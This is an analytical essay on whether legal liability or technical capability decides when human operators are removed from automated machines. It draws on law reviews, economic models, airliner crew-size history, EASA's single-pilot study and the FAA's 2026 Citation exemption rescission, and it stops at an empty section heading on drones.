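# Does Legal Liability or Technical Capability Decide When Human Operators Are Removed?

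## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Automated machines usually enter service under *human oversight*, which means that a person approves a machine's actions, watches and can intervene, or reviews what it did afterwards. A safety driver sits in the self-driving car, two pilots monitor the autopilot, and a doctor signs off on what the diagnostic software proposes. Some machines later reach *removal*, the point at which they start to run in ordinary service without the person who used to approve or watch them. Removal comes at very different times for machines that seem about equally good at their jobs. Driverless metro trains have carried passengers for decades and driverless trucks haul ore in mines, but airliners still carry two pilots even though they fly most of each trip on autopilot.

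The obvious explanation is capability, meaning how safely and reliably the machine does the task without an operator in the conditions where people use it. On this view, the operator is removed once the machine can do the task well enough alone. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that whether a business can run competitively with no human oversight is "a question of technical feasibility", and gives the example of the pocket calculator, since nobody expects an accountant to check its sums by hand. Engineers often talk the same way. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), discussing the energy industry, wanted a human in place at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

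The competing explanation is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm or, in criminal law, to be punished for it. Suppose a firm would have to pay for every accident involving a driverless machine, but for only some of those with a driver aboard. The firm would then have a reason to keep the driver, however well the machine works.

The strong claim is that liability predicts the date of removal better than capability does. The weak claim is that liability can delay removal after the machine is good enough. The two are easily confused but need different evidence. One well-documented case would establish the weak claim. Testing the strong claim requires ranking a whole population of machines by who is liable and again by how well they perform, then checking whether the liability ranking more closely matches the order in which operators were removed. A few striking delays would not establish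 the strong claim, because the same legal rules might apply to a hundred other machines whose operators were removed as soon as the machines were good enough.

### What the operator does

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human oversight. A human *in the loop* approves each decision. A human *on the loop* monitors the machine and steps in when something looks wrong. A human *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews overall performance, which takes little work even for large numbers of decisions but means the human notices harm to any one person late.

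Operators have been removed when a firm has no one in the loop or on the loop, even if it still employs someone who reads the monthly accident figures. Moving people from approving actions to watching machines is not removal, though it may save most of the labour if one person can watch many machines. Any comparison of removal dates across industries has to count the same step in each, or it will find differences that come only from the definitions used.

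A human's presence also doesn't guarantee oversight. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets this as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. People who can override a system often fail to do so. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided participants through a simulated fire. Every participant followed it past a clearly marked safe route towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

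An operator can also override a machine that was right, so having an operator does not necessarily lower the accident rate. Much of the argument about removal depends on whether the rate is lower with an operator or without one.

### Who pays

Where no contract settles the matter, English courts mostly apply *negligence*, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and caused foreseeable harm by that failure. *Strict liability* makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, even if they took reasonable care. *Product liability* falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), strict product liability in England typically covers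 AI only when it is part of a tangible product, not when it is pure software. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive lets courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

Another rule, vicarious liability, matters more than any of these when a human operator is removed. It makes an employer liable for harm that its employees wrongfully cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, addressed AI in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot itself be liable.

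If a courier firm's employee carelessly knocks over a pedestrian, the firm pays. If a pavement robot does the same job, on this reasoning the firm pays only if it was itself careless or some other rule makes it liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes one such rule. Some duties are "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, and a hospital that owes one is likely to be liable for harm its AI causes even if it took every care. Removing human operators can therefore reduce what a courier firm pays in damages without reducing what a hospital pays. This account of the law does not bind any court, and English judges have yet to work through such claims, but it does predict that liability gives courier firms more incentive to automate than hospitals.

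The *developer*, the firm that builds the machine or model, may also bear part of the loss. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable. Contracts can then reallocate the loss through an *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. SCL expects negotiations over such terms to settle the most important questions for many AI vendors and their customers. An indemnity protects its holder only if the firm that gave it can pay. If the party responsible for the harm is *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay what a court could award, the victim bears the loss.

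If an insured firm's premium rises and falls with its risk, the firm still pays for its accidents, but the cost is spread over time. If the premium is flat, the firm loses its financial incentive to reduce risk further. An insurer can also require a human operator as a condition of cover, in which case the insurer effectively decides whether the operator stays.

The *deployer*, the firm or person that puts the machine to work, usually decides when to remove the operator. The deployer considers its share of losses, which is the part of the expected cost of accidents that it pays after operators, developers, insurers and victims have borne theirs.

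Negligence law makes the claim hard to test. A careful firm may remove its operator once the machine is clearly safer alone, and a court that understands the machine will not find that negligent. Fagan makes a similar point about company directors, who could probably satisfy their duties without human checking once the software outperforms the human specialists. The UK taskforce goes further and warns professionals that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. If courts apply negligence well, liability follows capability, so both explanations predict the same removal date and comparing dates cannot separate them. The claim differs from the capability explanation only where the amount the deployer pays does not match how safe the machine is.

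### The moral crumple zone

The claim could fail if the operator takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The idea grew out of Elish's earlier work with Tim Hwang on the history of autopilot litigation.

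Elish's leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that had started automatically and were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also left a troublesome pipe in service for weeks. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation disengaged, leaving a startled crew in control, and 228 people were dead within four and a half minutes. American coverage focused first on the pilots, although Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the part.

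In the third case, the operator's whole job was to watch. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. Before those findings came out, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver.

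Operators are not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were brought against its manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons: the harm came to light only after months of inquiry, and the technician at the console had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. This suggests that operators are most at risk of blame when they could, in theory, have stepped in. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) expects the pattern to recur with medical chatbots, with a nurse blamed for failing to catch the system's recommendation of a dangerous combination of drugs.

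Elish's article deals with public perceptions of blame and expressly leaves legal liability aside, so it does not show that firms keep operators to save money by blaming them. The person the public blames can be different from the party that is legally liable. If the operator is an employee, the firm pays anyway, because employers are liable for their staff. Blaming the operator helps the firm mainly when the operator is self-employed or has separate insurance, as many doctors do, or when the penalty is one that money does not cover, such as a criminal record. The liability account therefore predicts that, other things equal, firms should keep contractors and separately insured professionals longer than ordinary staff.

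### A simple model

A small model makes the argument exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it describes no real machine. Let *w* be the operator's cost per trip and *L* the harm from an accident. Let *p1* and *p0* be the probabilities of an accident with and without the operator, and *s1* and *s0* the deployer's share of losses in each case. The deployer removes the operator when

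w + s1·p1·L > s0·p0·L

The left side is the deployer's cost per trip with the operator aboard, and the right side is its cost per trip without the operator. Suppose L = $10 million, w = $5 and p1 = 2 in a million. Accidents with the operator aboard then cost an average of $20 a trip, whoever pays.

| Example | Deployer's cost with operator | Deployer's cost without | Deployer's choice | Total cost with and without operator |
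|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) p0 = 1 in a million; s1 = s0 = 1 | $5 + $20 = $25 | $10 | Remove | $25 and $10 |
| (b) Same machine; s1 = 0.1, s0 = 1 | $5 + $2 = $7 | $10 | Keep | $25 and $10 |
| (c) p0 = 4 in a million; s1 = 1, s0 = 0.1 | $5 + $20 = $25 | $4 | Remove | $25 and $40 |

In (a), the deployer bears every loss and makes the right choice. In (b), the operator absorbs 90% of the blame. The machine is twice as safe alone, but the deployer keeps the operator because a trip costs the deployer $7 with an operator and $10 without one. In (c), a legal shield covers the deployer once the machine runs alone, so the deployer removes the operator even though accidents double and the total cost of a trip rises from $25 to $40.

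Liability therefore distorts the choice when removal changes the deployer's share. If the share is the same number *s* before and after, the condition reduces to w > s·(p0 − p1)·L. With *s* no greater than 1, a deployer who follows this rule never keeps an operator whose removal would lower total costs, but may remove one too early. With a constant share of one half and p0 = 2.8 in a million, the deployer removes the operator because its own costs fall from $15 to $14, while total costs rise from $25 to $28. A low share can therefore hasten removal on its own, but liability can delay removal only if the share rises when the operator leaves. Anyone who claims that liability is holding back a good machine needs some evidence of that increase.

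The model also shows how long a legal distortion delays the operator's removal. If the deployer in (a) bears all losses, it removes the operator as soon as p0 falls below 2.5 in a million. With the shares in (b), it waits until p0 falls below 0.7 in a million. The delay between these two thresholds is a little under two years if the machine's accident rate halves every year, and about eighteen years if it halves every ten. This counts somewhat against the strong claim, since even a large legal distortion may shift removal dates by less than differences in technical progress between industries do.

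Protecting operators from unfair blame could lead some of them to lose their jobs. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, proposes moving liability from humans in the loop to humans outside it. If the deployer took on that liability in (b), its share of the liability with the operator aboard would rise, and the deployer would remove the operator once that share passed 0.25.

The model leaves out several factors, including reputation, fear of prosecution, and the cost of redesigning a machine that had a seat for an operator. It also assumes that the deployer decides when to remove the operator. For a privately owned car, the developer decides whether the driver must keep watching, so the relevant shares are the developer's.

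### Why the name of a rule does not reveal the share

The model takes the shares as given. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows how far they can lie from what the name of a rule suggests. Shavell imagines roads on which every car drives itself and every accident involves two cars. Each traveller decides how much to spend on a safe vehicle and how far to travel, and gains

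W = b(y) − x − k·y·ŷ·q(x, x̂)·h

Here *y* is miles travelled, *b(y)* is the benefit of travelling them, and *x* is the money spent on safety. The number of encounters with other cars is k·y·ŷ, which grows with one's own mileage and with other people's (ŷ). The chance that an encounter ends in an accident is *q*, which falls as either side spends more on safety. In each accident the traveller loses *h* and the other car also loses *h*, so society loses 2*h*. A traveller who counts only their own loss buys too little safety and travels too far.

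In Shavell's example, two people, A and B, have 50 encounters a year, and each accident costs each of them $25,000. By spending $1,000 more on a safer car, A could cut the chance of an accident per encounter from 0.3% to 0.25%, which means 0.025 fewer accidents a year. This would save society $1,250, more than the safer car's extra cost, but A would save only $625 and so doesn't buy it.

If everyone is strictly liable for the harm they cause, A pays B $25,000, B pays A $25,000, and each ends up $25,000 poorer, just as they would without liability. Making manufacturers strictly liable doesn't change this result. They recover their payments through a fee per mile, so A pays $25,000 per accident through the fee and receives full compensation for the damage to A's own car. Shavell argues that liability wouldn't make cars safer either, because without it buyers would bear their own losses and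 demand the same level of safety themselves. This assumes that buyers know how safe each car is. When they don't, liability gives manufacturers a reason to build safer cars, because it makes them pay for risks that buyers can't see.

Under a fault rule, manufacturers pay other drivers only if their cars fall short of the proper standard. This rule does better on safety because manufacturers meet the standard to avoid liability. But travellers then bear only their own losses and still travel too much, and courts would have to set the standard for sensors, software and testing, which they poorly understand.

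Shavell proposes strict liability with the damages paid to the state. A bears a $25,000 loss and pays the state another $25,000 for B's loss. The accident therefore costs A the full $50,000, which makes the $1,000 safety improvement worth buying. The same holds for B, and the rule also works if the manufacturers make the payments. Since victims receive nothing from the other side, Shavell would leave compensation to the insurance people buy for themselves, which he considers cheaper than lawsuits. Liability insurance need not weaken the incentive, because insurers could observe mileage and risk and set premiums accordingly. The most serious objection is that two parties who both owe money to the state would rather not report the crash. Shavell replies that self-driving cars record their movements electronically, but concedes that concealment could make the scheme unworkable for other kinds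 of accident. He argues that the rule could apply to everyone, including human drivers, during the decades when self-driving cars will share the road with ordinary ones.

Shavell's paper assumes that travellers have already stopped driving, so it doesn't address the decision to remove an operator. But it matters for testing the claim, because a firm that faces "strict liability" may bear only half the cost of its accidents, and a test that sorts cases by legal label will therefore misclassify many of them. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability works tolerably well when the victims are pedestrians or others who do little damage in return. A company whose driverless truck hits another of its own trucks bears both losses whatever the liability rule.

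### A calibrated version of the weak claim

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, come closest to deriving the weak claim formally. In their model, a single firm develops a self-driving car, invests in its safety over time and chooses when to launch it. When one of its cars crashes, the firm pays a fixed fraction of the damage and consumers pay the rest. They fitted the model to the US car market, with damage of about $39,200 per vehicle per accident.

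A larger fraction makes the firm launch later. It also makes the firm invest less in safety at first, because sales will come later and be smaller. Stricter liability eventually produces the safest cars, but this takes about twenty years. For roughly the first eight years, the regime with no liability produces the safest cars. If its fraction exceeds 0.29, the firm never launches. A negligence rule avoids much of the delay.

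The 0.29 threshold deserves little weight. Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data for some of their parameters, including the cost of improving safety, and they chose values for which such a threshold exists. The paper shows that liability can hold back a product, but not how often it does, and the empirical studies they review find effects in both directions.

The result about investment is a bigger problem for the strong claim. If liability changes how much a firm spends on safety, then capability depends partly on liability. A driver may still be in the cab because the machine is mediocre, but the machine may be mediocre because the law made improving it unprofitable. Capability can also affect liability, as when a firm accepts liability to advertise its confidence in a good machine.

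### Rival predictors

Factors other than capability and liability also decide when operators are removed. The most direct is a veto by a regulator or legislature. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a defence case in a country whose law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the firm cannot limit its operators to watching, however good the system becomes. Similarly, Fagan notes, in the same article that calls oversight a question of feasibility, that Delaware requires every corporate director to be a natural person. Where a veto exists, its end determines when operators are removed, and who pays for accidents may be irrelevant until then.

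Labour power works like a private veto, because a union that can stop the trains can also keep drivers on them. If union power decides when operators are removed, then with the same technology and the same law, removal should come later where unions are strong and earlier where they are weak or where a new line never had drivers to organise.

Wages enter the model directly as *w*. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that companies have strong economic reasons to move to fully autonomous AI agents and save the cost of human supervisors. In example (b), raising the operator's cost from $5 to $9 a trip would be enough to lead the company to remove the operator under the same liability rules, because the total cost per trip would then be $11 with the operator and $10 without.

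Control of the surroundings is harder to assign to one explanation. Fencing a mine or sealing off a track makes the task easier and so raises capability, which is defined relative to the conditions of use. It also keeps out strangers, the people most likely to sue. A driverless machine behind a fence therefore fits both explanations equally well and is poor evidence for either.

Finally, operators often do other work, such as loading goods, calming passengers or leading an evacuation. Removing an operator therefore saves only the wage minus the value of that work. In example (a), an operator whose other work was worth more than $15 a trip would stay aboard even if the machine needed no help with driving.

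### Five telling observations

Since so many explanations predict that operators leave eventually, a list of dates settles little. Five kinds of event are more informative.

The clearest support for the weak claim is a case where a machine could run alone but the deployer kept the operator. It is hard to show that the machine was capable, because while an operator is aboard, the record shows only how the two perform together, and the machine's own accident rate has to be estimated. The best evidence is the same machine running alone somewhere else. Even then, one has to show that the operator wasn't kept because of a veto, a union or other useful work, and that the deployer's share of losses would have risen if the operator had been removed.

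Removing an operator too early suggests the opposite case, example (c). The evidence to look for is a liability shield, an indemnity or a judgment-proof subsidiary that was in place before the decision to remove the operator. Without one, the simpler explanation is that the deployer overestimated the machine.

Comparing the same machine under different liability rules, in two countries or two industries, is usually about as close to an experiment as researchers can get, because capability stays roughly fixed while liability varies. The comparison is imperfect because places with different liability rules also tend to have different regulators, wages and roads.

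Firms sometimes bring back a human operator without changing the machine. The machine's capability is the same in these cases, but the firm's estimate of it may have changed, because firms usually do this after an accident, which is evidence of how capable the machine was all along. The case for liability is stronger if a court ruling or an insurer's withdrawal prompted the decision.

The best test is a change in the liability rule while the machine stays the same. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act may provide such a test. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, the Act moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once a vehicle is autonomous enough. If operators leave soon after such a change, and the machines are no better than the year before, capability is a poor explanation. But legislators tend to rewrite liability when they think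 the technology is nearly ready, and they often grant permission to operate in the same statute, so a veto can end on the same day that liability shifts.

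## Airliner cockpits and unpiloted drones

Autopilots have flown aircraft for about a century, so courts and accident investigators were assigning fault for automated crashes long before self-driving cars existed. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang reviewed that history in Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*. They found that the focus stayed on human responsibility even as automation took over more of the humans' work, and they doubted that driverless cars would cause a legal crisis. They wanted the liability debate to take more account of designers and engineers, who know far more about the machine than its buyers do.

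In an early case, *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal court in Ohio considered a collision between an army plane flying on autopilot and a light aircraft. The court held that the people in charge of a plane under "robot control" still had to keep a proper lookout. The defendant was the government, which was liable for its crew as any employer is.

Airlines are in the same position, so a pilot who serves as a moral crumple zone may protect the reputation of the autopilot or its maker but doesn't reduce the damages the airline owes. If liability keeps pilots in the cockpit, it must do so in some other way.

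### How the flight engineer left

Until the 1980s many large airliners carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In 1948 American regulators required one on transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight rule with a test of whether the proposed crew could handle the workload. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

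Certification did not settle the crew size of the 737. For more than a decade, some American airlines flew it with two people in the cockpit and others with three. The chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives most of the details, and Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* gives the date for United.

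| Airline | Third crew member on the 737 | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha | Not required after 1971 | An arbitrator, who cited light traffic and fair weather |
| Frontier | Until 1976 | A contract that the pilots accepted |
| Wien | Until the dispute of 1977–79 | A strike, then a board appointed by President Carter |
| United | Until 1981 | Arbitrators had required it in 1970 |

Capability partly explains the differences in crew size, since Aloha had easier flying conditions, but those conditions don't explain the rest of the table. In 1973 an arbitrator found that Wien's conditions resembled United's more than Aloha's, but Wien went down to two pilots while United still carried three. Liability doesn't explain the difference either, because all four airlines operated in the same country and were liable for their employees' negligence. The airlines differed in the agreements they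 made with their pilots or that were imposed on them. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, gives a slightly different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, which says Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. In both accounts, the union had a large influence on crew size.

The dispute reached the White House in 1981. The FAA had certified a new model, the DC-9-80, for two pilots in August 1980, over ALPA's strong objections. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported that President Reagan's task force on crew size followed an agreement with the union that averted a walkout on 2 March. The task force had 120 days to complete its work, and its three members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general.

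ALPA and the flight engineers' union argued that a third person relieved the pilots at busy moments, helped spot traffic, and was available if a pilot fell ill. They also said the FAA had measured workload badly, by leaving out mental effort and by flying its tests without ordinary airline pilots. Manufacturers, airlines and many pilots replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that a bored extra crew member could be a distraction. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

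The task force rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, tried the Boeing 767's systems in a simulator and held ten days of public hearings. It also reviewed the accident record, on which earlier studies disagreed. Boeing had found that jets with two-person crews were safer, but a critic at Western Airlines redid the comparison using the official findings on the causes of accidents and got the opposite result. The task force compiled its own data without excluding any accidents, and concluded that the record of two-person crews was at least as good as that of larger crews. In 1980, aircraft with two-person crews made about 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and neither crew size had a fatal accident in that year's more than four million scheduled passenger flights.

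This is decent evidence but an imperfect comparison, because airlines flew different aircraft on different routes with each crew size. The task force itself warned against inferring causation from the trend, but it found unanimously that a third crew member on the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same view of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification.

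The task force also considered whether airlines might cut crews recklessly to save money. It thought they would not, because accidents would destroy public confidence, hurt revenue and endanger the airlines' own executives, who fly too. Its reasons did not include legal damages. The flight engineer's departure therefore fits a sequence in which the technology improved, the regulator relented in 1965, and the unions resisted at some airlines until 1981. Two pilots remained, so the change reduced the crew but did not fully remove human operators.

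### One pilot awake, one asleep

The next cut would be from two pilots to one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a main reason is that large airliners carry ten to a hundred times as many people as the small aircraft that one pilot may fly. With that many people aboard, even a tiny increase in the probability of a crash outweighs the wage saved by removing a pilot.

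Travel Tomorrow reported that Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 for approval of a more modest step, which EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. Both pilots would be present for takeoff and landing, but during the cruise one could leave the cockpit to sleep while the other flew alone. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* explained in 2023 that this appeals to airlines because some long flights could carry two pilots instead of three or four.

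EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. The group's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) first describes how two pilots handle a normal flight, dividing the work into four jobs: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with emergencies. The researchers broke these jobs down into scenarios, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and considered what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

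European rules already let one pilot fly alone while the other naps in the seat for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to wake up properly. The simulated concept extended this solo period to 150 minutes, including the time for the sleeping pilot to wake and be briefed.

The experiment on sleep, fatigue and boredom used an Airbus A320 simulator. Pilots flying alone had a comfortable workload but were bored throughout. They reported high fatigue in 80% of the crews, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. The sleeping pilot is the backup in an emergency, but earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The experiment did not detect any effect of sleep inertia on performance, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. The engine fire result offers limited reassurance,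 because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and there were few participants. Crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

The other experiment used an A350 simulator and concentrated on failures. A complex system fault could give the lone pilot a high workload, though this varied a lot between crews. One pilot, handling a medical emergency in the cabin alone, chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake went unnoticed until the second pilot returned. Almost all the participants worried about having nobody to check their decisions. Most also had trouble obeying the rule that a newly woken pilot must wait before taking part, and they thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of an emergency.

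The hardest problem was pilot incapacitation. In an old simulation study cited by Rutten and colleagues, a second pilot took about a minute and a half on average to notice it. A second pilot can also ask questions if something seems odd. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. A camera can track drooping eyelids, but perhaps not behind sunglasses. Software can flag senseless inputs, but a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods in cruise. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but that would be too slow for some emergencies and impossible on cargo flights without cabin crew.

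In American records for 1980–89 quoted by Rutten and colleagues, pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and similar flights, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 such events, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Modern automation would improve on the single-pilot figures, but the comparison still gives a reason to keep the second pilot that is based on safety, not liability.

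Some obstacles were more mundane. The pilot flying must stay belted in, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety could not currently be demonstrated. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes the fuller wording, which takes "the current cockpit design" as the reference. The study did not find that the proposal is dangerous. The manufacturers said that their new aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition and support the briefings, but they did not give the researchers details of these systems, so nobody could estimate how well they would work. The conclusion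 therefore applies more to existing cockpits than to the ones Airbus wants to build.

EASA's test is also stricter than the one a firm would apply. EASA requires an accident probability no higher than with two pilots, and doesn't count the wages saved. In the first section's example, a firm bearing every loss would remove the operator once the machine's accident probability fell to 2.5 in a million, while a regulator demanding equivalence would wait until it fell to 2 in a million. The regulator's test therefore determines when the operator is removed.

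The saving may be smaller than the manufacturers hoped. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, assuming that the limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. An airline would then pay for new equipment and training and still need its extra pilots on the longest flights.

EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 before the study appeared, as Goytia (2025) reported that January in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the study, the agency made the question part of its work on a "smart cockpit". According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, it first wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected that without regulatory support Airbus's Dragonfly automation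 project might stay at the research stage for some years.

The unions kept campaigning. In a statement reprinted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots' federation said the study validated its concerns but was "not a final verdict". In the United States, ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* asks the government to keep the present minimum crew and Congress to affirm that every airliner needs at least two pilots.

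It is hard to say how far such pressure influenced EASA. Pilots' groups sat on the study's consultation panel, but so did Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the subject became "very sensitive" as unions and professional associations took an interest. EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website in 2023 and kept them away from public events. This shows that the agency was nervous about publicity, but not that the unions changed the findings, which rest on engineering problems.

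### What an airline owes its passengers

For international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 governs what airlines pay to injured passengers and the families of the dead. If an accident on board, or during boarding or leaving, kills or injures a passenger, the airline must pay proven damages up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit of account), or roughly $200,000, per passenger, whether or not anyone was careless. Damages above that amount are not capped, but the airline can avoid paying the excess by proving that the harm did not result from negligence by the airline, its employees or its agents, or that it resulted solely from someone else's negligence. The airline can try to recover what it paid from others, such as the aircraft's manufacturer.

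None of these rules mentions the number of pilots. If an airline went from two pilots to one, it would still owe the first $200,000. Above that amount, victims could newly argue that flying with one pilot was itself negligent, though an airline following its regulator's rules would have a reasonable answer. But an airline already has to prove it was not at fault to avoid paying, which is difficult after most crashes. Because it already bears nearly all of passengers' losses, removing a pilot could add little to its share, so the first section's model predicts that capability and regulation will decide when pilots are removed.

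Removing the last pilot might even lower the airline's share. If courts follow the UK taskforce's reasoning and hold that software is not anyone's employee or agent, an airline whose pilotless aircraft crashed because of a hidden software fault might prove that neither it nor its staff had been careless, and owe only the first layer. It would also have a stronger claim against the manufacturer, which could not put part of the blame on a pilot.

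Liability is most plausible as an explanation in the case of manufacturers. If a pilot can be blamed for an accident, some of the losses shift from the manufacturer to the airline, so a manufacturer might want to keep a pilot. Yet Airbus and Dassault were the firms asking for fewer pilots at the controls. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because their proposal always keeps one pilot flying, and that pilot could still be blamed.

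The Convention doesn't cover people on the ground, and national law governs most domestic flights, though the EU also applies the Convention's rules to its airlines' domestic flights. Insurance could also make the prediction wrong. If insurers charged more for one-pilot flights than the accident risk justified, removing the second pilot would raise the airline's costs, and liability would affect the decision.

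Airliners are therefore limited evidence against the strong claim. Liability hardly varied between the airlines that flew the 737 with two people and those that flew it with three, so it can't explain the difference in crew size. For the same reason, airliners can't show what would happen if liability did change.

### A second pilot put back

In September 2026 the FAA announced the end of exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. The decision restored the requirement for a second pilot, although the aircraft had not changed. It affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

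The FAA's single-pilot exemptions went back to 1984, when the agency saw no data showing that a single pilot was less safe and wanted to reduce costs for operators. It later began giving them to training companies, which tested pilots and approved them to fly alone. FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that a review begun in 2024 found incomplete records, some training on devices the exemptions did not allow, and some examiners who had falsified records. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training company, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended.

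The notice also reports that, over 18 years, these Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of lighter Cessna jets flown by one pilot. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing pilot, because the aircraft differ too, and the FAA calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown. It would be better to compare the same jets with one pilot and with two. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, came closer to that in October, when he said that single-pilot flights under the exemption had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot flights. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports the remark without the underlying numbers. Two-pilot crews may also include more professionals, which could explain the difference.

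Two recent crashes added to the pressure. In May 2025 a Citation flown by a single pilot crashed, killing all six people aboard and injuring eight on the ground. The FAA found that the pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. In December 2025 another Citation, flown without a qualified co-pilot, crashed at Statesville, North Carolina. Investigators had not yet determined the cause of either crash when the FAA issued its notice.

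Owners' groups objected and asked to see the FAA's data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). They also requested a delay and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). They complained that the FAA was punishing pilots who had followed the rules along with those who had not. Bedford agreed to keep talking. One option is for owners to obtain a formal modification to the aircraft's certification, with extra training, as some other countries allow.

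The FAA's reasons don't include a court ruling or an insurer's withdrawal, so the episode doesn't support the liability explanation. Nor is it purely about capability, since much of the complaint concerns bad training and false paperwork. The notice also indicates that the FAA wanted someone it could hold to the rules. This is easy to confuse with liability, but liability concerns who compensates the victims of a crash. An airline that holds an exemption remains responsible for its pilots, and if it loses the exemption, they must stop. A training company had no further involvement with a Citation pilot's flights after signing the pilot off, and the pilot might not even learn that the exemption was gone.

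### Drones without a licensed pilot

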